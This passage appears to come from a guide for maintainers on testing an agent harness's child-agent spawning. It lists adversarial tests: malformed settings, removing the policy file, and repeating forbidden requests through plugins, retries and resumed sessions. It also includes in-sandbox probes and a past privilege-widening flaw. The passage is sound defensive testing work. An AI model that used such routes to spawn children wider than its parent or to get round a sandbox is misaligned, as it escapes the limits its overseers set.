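A maintainer can begin by listing every setting the launch code reads, which is usually more than the schema defines. The tests below use that list. Each test should inspect the settings the child actually runs with, or confirm that no child started.

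| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Send each unlisted setting at the top level, inside every batch item and inside nested objects | Refusal that names the field |
| Send the same batch as a list and as text | Identical treatment |
| Use `null`, wrong types, NaN, infinity, negative numbers and look-alike names | Refusal |
| Leave out every optional field | No access beyond the parent's |
| Request a stricter setting than the default | The stricter setting, or a refusal |
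| Try every agent type under every type of parent | No child wider than its parent |
| Remove the policy file or make the check crash | No child |
| Repeat a forbidden request through typed commands, plugins, scheduled jobs, retries and resumed sessions | Refusal on every path |
| Tighten the parent's settings between a failed start and its retry | The tighter settings |
| Replay a sample of ordinary calls from real use | Nearly all succeed |

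A program can generate thousands of combinations of agent types and parents and check the same rule for each. Replaying ordinary calls helps catch a harness that refuses too much, which would lead users to turn the checks off.

Some tests should run inside the child, because a harness can report that a sandbox is active when it never started. These tests should have the child try to write a harmless file outside its folder and list the names of its environment variables. Li and colleagues inspected their containers for a similar reason.

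Every fix for a flaw should also add a permanent test, as OpenClaw's `/acp spawn` fix did. Maintainers need to run all of these tests on each release, even one that changes only a default, because a new default can widen access, as OpenClaw's higher depth limit did.
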